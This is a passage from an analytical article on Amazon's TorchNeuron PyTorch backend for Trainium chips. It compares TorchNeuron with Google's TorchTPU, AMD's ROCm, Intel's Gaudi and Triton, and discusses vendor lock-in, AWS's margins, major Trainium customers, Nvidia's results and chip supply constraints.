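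The two sides are mostly talking about different teams. Suppose that adapting a training script took five weeks with Amazon's earlier software and takes one with TorchNeuron, and that checking the results and setting up a server takes another five weeks either way. A team with no custom kernels would finish in six weeks instead of ten, a saving of 40%. A team that also has to rewrite eight kernels, at two weeks each, would need 22 weeks instead of 26, which saves only 15%. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold.)

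TorchNeuron helps both teams equally with a first trial. Either can now find out in a few days whether most of its model works on Trainium before deciding whether to finish the move.

### How four other attempts compare

Other companies have tried to loosen CUDA's hold, and they have attacked different layers:

| Chip | Device name in PyTorch | Existing CUDA kernels | Triton kernels | Languages for new kernels |
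|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | `neuron` | Rewrite | Rewrite | NKI |
| Google TPU | `tpu` | Rewrite | Rewrite | Pallas, Helion |
| AMD GPU | `cuda` | Convert the source code | Run, but may need tuning | HIP, Triton |
| Intel Gaudi | `hpu` | Rewrite | Rewrite | TPC C |

#### Google's TorchTPU

TorchTPU is the closest comparison. Google and Meta began work on it in mid-2025 and released it as open source on 20 October 2026, the same day as TorchNeuron. Like TorchNeuron, it registers through PrivateUse1, translates operators into StableHLO and bypasses TorchInductor. Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchTPU* that Google built it to overcome much the same problems with PyTorch/XLA that Trainium users had.

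TorchTPU's progress shows how quickly a new backend can improve its coverage. In a test from the spring of 2026, van Greunen and colleagues downloaded 4,315 models from Hugging Face, and 2,968 of them (68.8%) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 failed because of just 14 unsupported operators. Most of the other failures came from problems with scripts, the system or the models themselves. By October, Simpson reported about 450 supported operators and successful runs of the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models. Amazon's gaps in operator support may be similarly short-lived, at least for popular models.

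Speed is harder. The same slides give these times for early versions of TorchTPU:

| Test | Plain eager mode | Eager mode with fusion | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training step | 0.64 s | 0.29 s | 0.047 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.067 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training step | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.85 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training step on 8 TPUs | 40 s | 25 s | 25 s |

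Compiling makes the small Gemma model almost 14 times as fast as plain eager mode, but it makes the Llama training step on eight TPUs only 1.6 times as fast. TorchNeuron also starts in plain eager mode by default. A developer who changes only the device name and times the result could easily conclude that the chip is slow.

Even compiled code may not reach full speed. Simpson says that changing one word won't give peak TPU performance, because a model's tensor shapes, its operators and the way it is split among chips may suit a GPU better. Van Greunen and colleagues give the example of attention heads with 64 numbers per token, when 128 or 256 would suit a TPU better. Trainium is similar, since a head of 64 uses only half of its tensor engine when calculating attention scores.

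No backend can remove this form of lock-in. A team can change the head size in its next model, but a model it has already trained keeps the shapes its designers chose for a GPU.

TorchTPU is further along than TorchNeuron in some ways. Simpson says some of Google Cloud's largest customers use it in production for training and inference. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google has tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs and reached up to 52% utilization with the language model Qwen3-8B. These are Google's own figures, but they cover large-scale training, for which public TorchNeuron results are scarce.

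Google is still working on some of the same weaknesses that Amazon has. It wants to avoid recompiling for each new shape and to supply precompiled kernels, including a "tpuBLAS" library. The name suggests that both companies still lack an equivalent of Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

#### AMD's ROCm

AMD makes GPUs, so it could imitate CUDA more directly. Its software platform, ROCm, dates from 2016. In the ROCm build of PyTorch, the device name is still `cuda`, and `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True` on a machine with an AMD GPU. The GPU script from earlier, which would silently train on the CPU of a Trainium server, would use the AMD chip.

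AMD also has a language for custom kernels, HIP, which is so similar to CUDA C++ that AMD's tools can convert much of the source code automatically. Some kernels still need changes by hand. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's main data-center GPUs use groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes groups of 32 can give wrong results or run slowly.

By this measure, ROCm makes it easier to leave Nvidia than TorchNeuron does. Yet Nvidia had about 80% of the market for AI accelerators in June 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Amazon May Sell Its AI Chips* (2026), which gives a range of 75–87%. Unreliable software was one reason for AMD's slow progress. When SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI300X in late 2024, it found so many bugs in the public software that it couldn't train models properly without AMD's help.

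AMD's position has improved since then. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, and the serving program vLLM supports them. ROCm's record suggests that Amazon shouldn't expect developers to switch quickly just because PyTorch code now runs on Trainium. They also need to see that it keeps running from one release to the next, which takes years.

#### Intel's Gaudi

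Intel's Gaudi is the most discouraging example for Amazon. Like Trainium, it is a specialized AI chip with its own device name and communication library. Intel's *PyTorch Support Matrix* lists support for eager mode, `torch.compile`, DDP, FSDP, DTensor, `torch.profiler` and vLLM, much like AWS's list for TorchNeuron. Intel has also stopped developing lazy execution.

Intel automates some of the code changes that developers make by hand on Trainium. Its GPU Migration Toolkit converts calls to `cuda` into calls to Gaudi's `hpu` device and replaces NCCL with Intel's own library. But Intel doesn't support custom CUDA or Triton operators on Gaudi, so custom kernels pose the same problem there as on Trainium.

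None of this made Gaudi a success. In October 2024, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the chip would miss its $500 million sales target for the year, and gave difficult software as one reason. A year later, Intel announced that its next AI chip for data centers, Crescent Island, would be a GPU.

A long list of supported PyTorch features isn't enough to draw developers away from CUDA. But Amazon has an advantage that Intel lacked, because it owns a large cloud and can offer its chip to customers who already rent computers there. It also has more reason to keep fixing the software, since it uses Trainium for its own services.

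#### Triton

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, aims to loosen CUDA's hold at the kernel layer rather than the framework layer. A Triton kernel describes work on tiles of data, and a compiler for each chip divides that work among threads. This let IBM run the same attention kernels on GPUs from three makers. Developers who never write Triton also use it through TorchInductor.

Triton has reduced developers' dependence on the CUDA language more than any single chip company has, but this mainly benefits other GPU makers. When a developer rewrites a CUDA kernel in Triton, AMD's customers may be able to use it immediately, while Amazon's customers still have to rewrite it in NKI. Nvidia has also developed its own tile language, cuTile.

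Helion, a newer kernel language from the PyTorch project, may be more relevant to Amazon. van Greunen and colleagues list it for both GPUs and TPUs. If Amazon supported Helion on Trainium, developers could write some new kernels once for all three kinds of chip, but they would still have to rewrite existing CUDA kernels.

### Exchanging Nvidia for AWS

A customer who moves to Trainium relies less on Nvidia and more on Amazon. How much more depends on the code the customer writes.

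The model code is the easiest part to take elsewhere. It is ordinary PyTorch, so a developer can move it to a GPU by changing the device name back to `cuda` and switching the `torch.compile` backend. The trained parameters are ordinary tensors, which a script can save on Trainium and load on a GPU. The compiled NEFFs don't run on other chips, but the developer can compile the model again. This is an improvement on NeuronX Distributed, which tied the training code to Amazon's chips.

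NKI kernels, however, run only on Amazon's chips, so each one adds to the work of switching to another chip, just as a CUDA kernel does for an Nvidia user. A team that tunes its model more closely for Trainium is likely to have more of these kernels. Padding sizes, batch sizes and network settings also need to be retested on a new chip, but they are easier to change.

A team can limit the problem by keeping a plain PyTorch version of every kernel:

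```python
def square(x):
    if x.device.type == "neuron":
        return square_nki(x)       # hand-written kernel for Trainium
    return x * x                   # works on any other device
```

The team can also test the kernel against the plain version. If the team later returns to GPUs, the model works on the first day, though it may be slow until someone adds a GPU kernel. For attention, the plain version should call PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention`, which already has fast GPU kernels.

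TorchNeuron is open source, but its users still depend on Amazon's hardware. Frontier points out that AWS controls the chip, the Neuron compiler and runtime, and the cloud capacity. For now, Amazon is also the only company that rents out Trainium chips. Nvidia is likewise the only maker of its chips, but many companies rent them out, so a customer who dislikes one cloud's prices can take the same CUDA code to another.

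Google has started to loosen this kind of tie for TPUs. ServerNews reports that Google sells TPU systems to other companies and that Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027. Developers who stay with Oracle because their databases are there will then be able to use TPUs without moving their data. Amazon's plan to sell Trainium to outside data centers could have a similar effect if other cloud companies buy the chips and rent them out.

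Trainium adds fairly little dependence on Amazon for a company that already keeps its data and most of its software on AWS, if it avoids writing many NKI kernels. It can also rent Nvidia GPUs from AWS. A company that uses GPUs from several clouds gives up more independence by moving to Trainium. It would be wise to keep its GPU version working and test it regularly, because it can take a competitor's lower price only if its code still runs there.

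## Who rents Trainium, and what the release means for Nvidia

Amazon competes with Nvidia but also buys Nvidia's GPUs in very large numbers and rents them out alongside Trainium. It earns money whichever chip a customer chooses, though probably not the same amount.

SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each chip costs to own show why. If AWS charged 1.5 times its cost for a GB300 and 2.5 times its cost for a Trainium3, as in the earlier example, an hour's rent would divide up like this:

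| | Nvidia GB300 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $3.47 | $2.63 |
| Chip costs AWS | $2.31 | $1.05 |
| AWS keeps | $1.16 | $1.58 |

If both chips did the same work in that hour, AWS would keep 36% more even though the customer paid less. The markups are invented, but they show how the customer and Amazon can both gain from a move to Trainium. Those gains come from money Amazon would otherwise have spent on Nvidia's chips.

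In a statement that Amazon (2026) published earlier in the year, Jassy predicts that Trainium will eventually save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expects it to add "several hundred basis points" to AWS's operating margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 300 of them would add $300 million in profit on $10 billion of inference revenue. A capital saving of $30 billion would be about 14% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026.

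Trainium also strengthens Amazon's bargaining position with Nvidia. A cloud company whose customers accept only Nvidia GPUs has little choice but to pay Nvidia's price. Amazon could already move its own services and customers with specialist engineers to Trainium. If TorchNeuron lets ordinary PyTorch users move too, Amazon can more credibly threaten to buy fewer GPUs.

For now, Amazon is buying more Nvidia GPUs. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said at re:Invent on 1 December that AWS has the world's largest fleet of them and will add 2 million more over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That day AWS began renting out servers with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Amazon also buys AMD's GPUs (Fierce Network, 2026, *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*). Nvidia is itself an AWS customer, and Amazon (2026) lists it among the companies that signed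 new AWS agreements around the third quarter.

### Revenue and commitments

Amazon usually combines Trainium's revenue with that of its other chips, including Graviton and Nitro, which don't compete with GPUs. Graviton is a CPU, and Nitro is a card that handles networking and security in AWS's servers.

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year. In February 2026, Amazon reported a combined run rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton. With its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported over $20 billion for Trainium, Graviton and Nitro. By July, according to Amazon, the chips business had passed a run rate of $25 billion.

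The second figure includes Nitro and the first doesn't, so the apparent doubling of revenue between the first two announcements isn't a like-for-like comparison. The rise from $20 billion to $25 billion is probably a better guide to growth. Trainium's own share is less clear. Early in the year, Jassy called Trainium a "multibillion-dollar" business by annual run rate, as quoted in CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*.

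Amazon has also estimated how much revenue its chips business would have as a separate company. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion a year, compared with a reported run rate of just over $20 billion. The higher figure presumably counts the chips AWS uses as if AWS had bought them. It is the fairer figure to compare with Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia receives the full price when it sells a chip, while Amazon collects rent over several years.

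Customers have promised to spend far more on Trainium than they do now. MarketBeat reports over $225 billion in commitments for Trainium alone as of the first-quarter call. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the third-quarter call in October, says that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than 20-fold in a year. That figure is harder to use because it doesn't separate the two chips and the growth could have started from a small base.

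AWS's order backlog, the services customers have contracted for but not yet received, has also reportedly reached $578 billion, up from $496 billion in July. The backlog covers everything AWS sells, including storage, databases and Nvidia GPUs, so only part of it is for Trainium.

### How many chips Amazon installs

Jassy said on the October call that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install

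31.5 million seconds in a year ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million chips a year.

This is close to an earlier count. Amazon said with its first-quarter results that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. That is at least a million Trainium chips a year. Garman's plan for 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years also averages about a million a year.

But chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. AWS says its Vera Rubin systems do two and a half times as much inference as the previous GB300 systems, and Trainium3 roughly matched the GB300 chip for chip in the coding-agent benchmark. So Nvidia could supply most of the added capacity even if the numbers of new chips were equal.

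### Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's own services

Anthropic is the best-known Trainium customer. In February, Amazon said Anthropic was using more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in a cluster called Project Rainier to train Claude. This was over a third of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had received by then. A later investment article on Webull puts Project Rainier at over 1 million Trainium chips. That is plausible given how fast Amazon has been installing them, but the figure is second-hand.

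Chen and Patel add that Anthropic uses both Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models and to generate text for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Their view that Trainium used to be worse for research than for inference is compatible with Amazon's account of Project Rainier, because a lab can train a finished design on Trainium and try out new designs on other chips.

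Anthropic has secured up to five gigawatts of present and future Trainium capacity. AI companies often measure large chip orders by the electricity the chips need, because the power supply limits how many a data center can run. For comparison, AWS added 3.9 gigawatts across all its services in the year before Jassy's remarks in early 2026.

Part of this commitment is firm. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the prospectus for its stock market flotation, as reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). That is an average of $11 billion a year. The sum covers AWS services in general, so some of it could go to storage or ordinary servers.

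Anthropic also has other suppliers. The $110 billion is 28% of the at least $389.9 billion it has promised to cloud and computing companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceXAI. Its total spending on compute could reach $567 billion, and it plans to have its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, Amazon's largest known Trainium customer, is therefore well placed to move work elsewhere if another chip becomes cheaper.

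Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, so Anthropic's choice of Amazon's chips doesn't only reflect their quality. Even so, Anthropic's minimum spending on AWS is more than three times both amounts combined.

OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS, starting in 2027. This may be the more telling deal for Amazon, because OpenAI has less experience with the chip. But most of the use is yet to come, and the commitment doesn't show how well OpenAI's software runs on Trainium today.

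Meta's deal is for Graviton rather than Trainium, according to Converge Digest (2026), which lists Uber as a customer for both. Amazon's third-quarter results also list a new AWS agreement with Meta but don't specify a chip, so they aren't evidence that Meta will use Trainium. Graviton is an ordinary processor, so it can run PyTorch without TorchNeuron.

Amazon is another very large user of Trainium. Its Bedrock service lets companies use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others without renting particular chips. In February Amazon said that more than 100,000 companies used Bedrock and that Trainium2 handled most of its inference. Bedrock customers send text to a model, so they never write PyTorch code for Trainium and may not know which chip produced the answer. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier. This growth adds to demand for Trainium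 without requiring outside developers to install TorchNeuron.

### Who needed TorchNeuron

Anthropic and OpenAI made their commitments well before TorchNeuron's public release, and Anthropic was already using Trainium at very large scale. Companies like these can pay specialists to make up for weak software. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on chips and employs 50 kernel engineers at $1 million each, the engineers cost 1% as much as the chips. They pay for themselves if they make the chips slightly more than 1% more productive.

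If such an engineer costs $500,000 a year, a start-up that spends only $500,000 a year on chips can't recover the salary through any speedup, because even free computing would save no more than that. The start-up needs software that works reasonably well without a specialist.

Chen and Patel describe TorchNeuron as aimed at "everyone who isn't a frontier-lab kernel engineer". That description fits the early users Amazon named, such as Cartesia and the Lieber Institute, as well as many people inside the big labs. A researcher at Anthropic who wants to try a new layer for an afternoon may prefer eager mode to asking a colleague for a custom kernel. TorchNeuron could therefore bring more research to Trainium even at companies that already rent it.

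Amazon said in July, before the release, that a growing number of AI start-ups had adopted Trainium. TorchNeuron should make that easier, but a start-up that moves to Trainium now might have done so anyway.

Amazon would need many small customers to match the revenue from one large lab. If 1,000 companies each began renting $1 million of Trainium a year, Amazon would gain $1 billion in annual revenue. That would be a good result for free software, but only about a tenth of Anthropic's average minimum annual spending on AWS.

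### Nvidia's quarter

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate Nvidia would take in $463 billion a year. That is more than 18 times the latest run rate for Amazon's whole chips business and about nine times the $50 billion that Amazon estimated in the spring for a stand-alone chip company.

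Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by about $59 billion in a year. That increase is more than nine times the total quarterly revenue of Amazon's chips business, which was also growing quickly and brings in $25 billion a year, or a little over $6 billion a quarter.

These results don't show whether TorchNeuron has weakened CUDA's hold. Amazon's third quarter ended on 30 September, before the release, and Nvidia's quarter ended in late October, only days after it. Developers had no time to move a serious workload, since Deepgram's port took months even with help from AWS.

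The effect on GPU orders would come later still. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Amazon has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters. It can probably adjust those plans, but if it mostly keeps to them, a shift in customer demand at the end of 2026 might not reduce Nvidia's sales much before late 2028.

Nvidia's revenue can also rise while its market share falls. If the market for AI chips doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion and Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 70%, its sales would still rise 75%, from $80 billion to $140 billion, even though customers had become more willing to use other chips. To detect an effect from TorchNeuron, an analyst would need to know what share of new PyTorch workloads starts on Trainium, and how many of those would otherwise have run on Nvidia chips.

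### How investors and analysts reacted

Amazon's shares rose 5% on the morning of the announcement, when Morgan Stanley also recommended them. They fell ten days later, after Amazon reported its third-quarter results. Herrera reports an initial drop of 5% in after-hours trading, and D'Innocenzio (2026) reports 7% in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Both mention worries about Amazon's heavy AI spending, and Herrera also points to weak advertising growth.

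The spending worries are relevant to Trainium, if not specifically to TorchNeuron. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. A cheaper chip would reduce that strain if enough customers used it. Jassy told investors that owning the chip gives AWS "some structural cost advantages".

Specialist analysts have been more enthusiastic. Chen and Patel call the move to native PyTorch "a major course correction" and expect it to "meaningfully broaden Trainium3 adoption". Their view is more useful than a share price because they had used the software themselves, but it is still a forecast about customers, based largely on the experience of expert engineers.

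### New chips and sales outside AWS

AWS's hardware announcements at re:Invent included Trainium3SR, a new chip for faster inference. Xie and colleagues explain that it is based on SRAM, which is memory built into the chip. SRAM is much faster than the main memory of an ordinary Trainium3 but takes up a lot of space, so a chip can hold far less of it. Each user gets quicker answers, but a large model has to be spread over many chips.

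Garman also said that Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. This could matter as much as its speed, because a data center with a fixed electricity supply could do twice as much work.

These announcements give little indication of how many developers have adopted TorchNeuron. The launch figure of more than 30 early customers is a count of companies, some of which may have run only small trials.

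Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside AWS could eventually make TorchNeuron more important. In December 2025, Amazon put Annapurna Labs in an organization that reports directly to Jassy instead of to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues say that Annapurna has its own profit-and-loss account, so it has more reason to find buyers other than AWS. A company that installs Trainium in its own building would need to run PyTorch code without Bedrock or AWS's ready-made servers, which TorchNeuron could make possible.

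Xie and colleagues expect the chip on sale in late 2027 to be Trainium3. Amazon should already be installing Trainium4 in its own data centers by then, so outside buyers may have to choose between an older Amazon chip and a newer one from Nvidia.

### Is software or supply the limit?

If Amazon can already rent out every Trainium chip it gets, better software can't raise the total much in the short run. Most of Amazon's statements point that way:

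- **February 2026:** customers had taken all the Trainium2 supply.
- **Later in the first half of the year:** customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and a significant part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from wide availability.
- **July:** Jassy said Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). A summary of the same call in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) says that customers had already booked most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028.
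- **October:** customers were taking new AI chips almost as fast as AWS installed them.

Amazon has an interest in telling investors that its chips are sold out, and the July and October statements cover Nvidia GPUs as well as Trainium. But Anthropic's minimum payments appear in a prospectus, which is stronger evidence than a remark on an earnings call.

"Supply" here includes TSMC's manufacturing capacity, memory from other companies, and Amazon's buildings and electricity. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links Amazon's decision to sell Trainium to TSMC's capacity. If Amazon can get more chips than it has power for, that would explain why it plans to sell some to companies with their own data centers while its own customers are waiting.

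Trainium's old software may also have limited demand for the chips. Full order books reflect demand from a few very large customers and Amazon's own services, but they don't show how many ordinary PyTorch developers rented GPUs instead because the software was too hard to use. Garman's 2 million new GPUs suggest that many AWS customers still want Nvidia's chips, although a shortage of Trainium would also lead Amazon to buy more GPUs.

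Amazon's spending on testing suggests it takes the software problem seriously. If the 80,000 cores it can use for automated testing are in 10,000 chips, and each chip costs as much to own as a Trainium3, the test fleet costs about $92 million a year. Amazon could rent out those chips instead, and would probably find customers quickly because supply is so tight.

How much Trainium revenue can grow through 2027 depends more on chip supply than on software, but software has more influence over who the customers are. Amazon now depends heavily on a few labs that can negotiate hard and have other suppliers. With TorchNeuron, it could rent some of the same chips to hundreds of smaller companies, which would probably pay higher prices and be less able to leave all at once.

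Those companies still need to get the chips. Millward reports that Amazon is saving "a fair bit of capacity" while it plans for its largest deals. If little of that capacity is Trainium, a developer could port a model in a week and then wait months for enough chips to run it.
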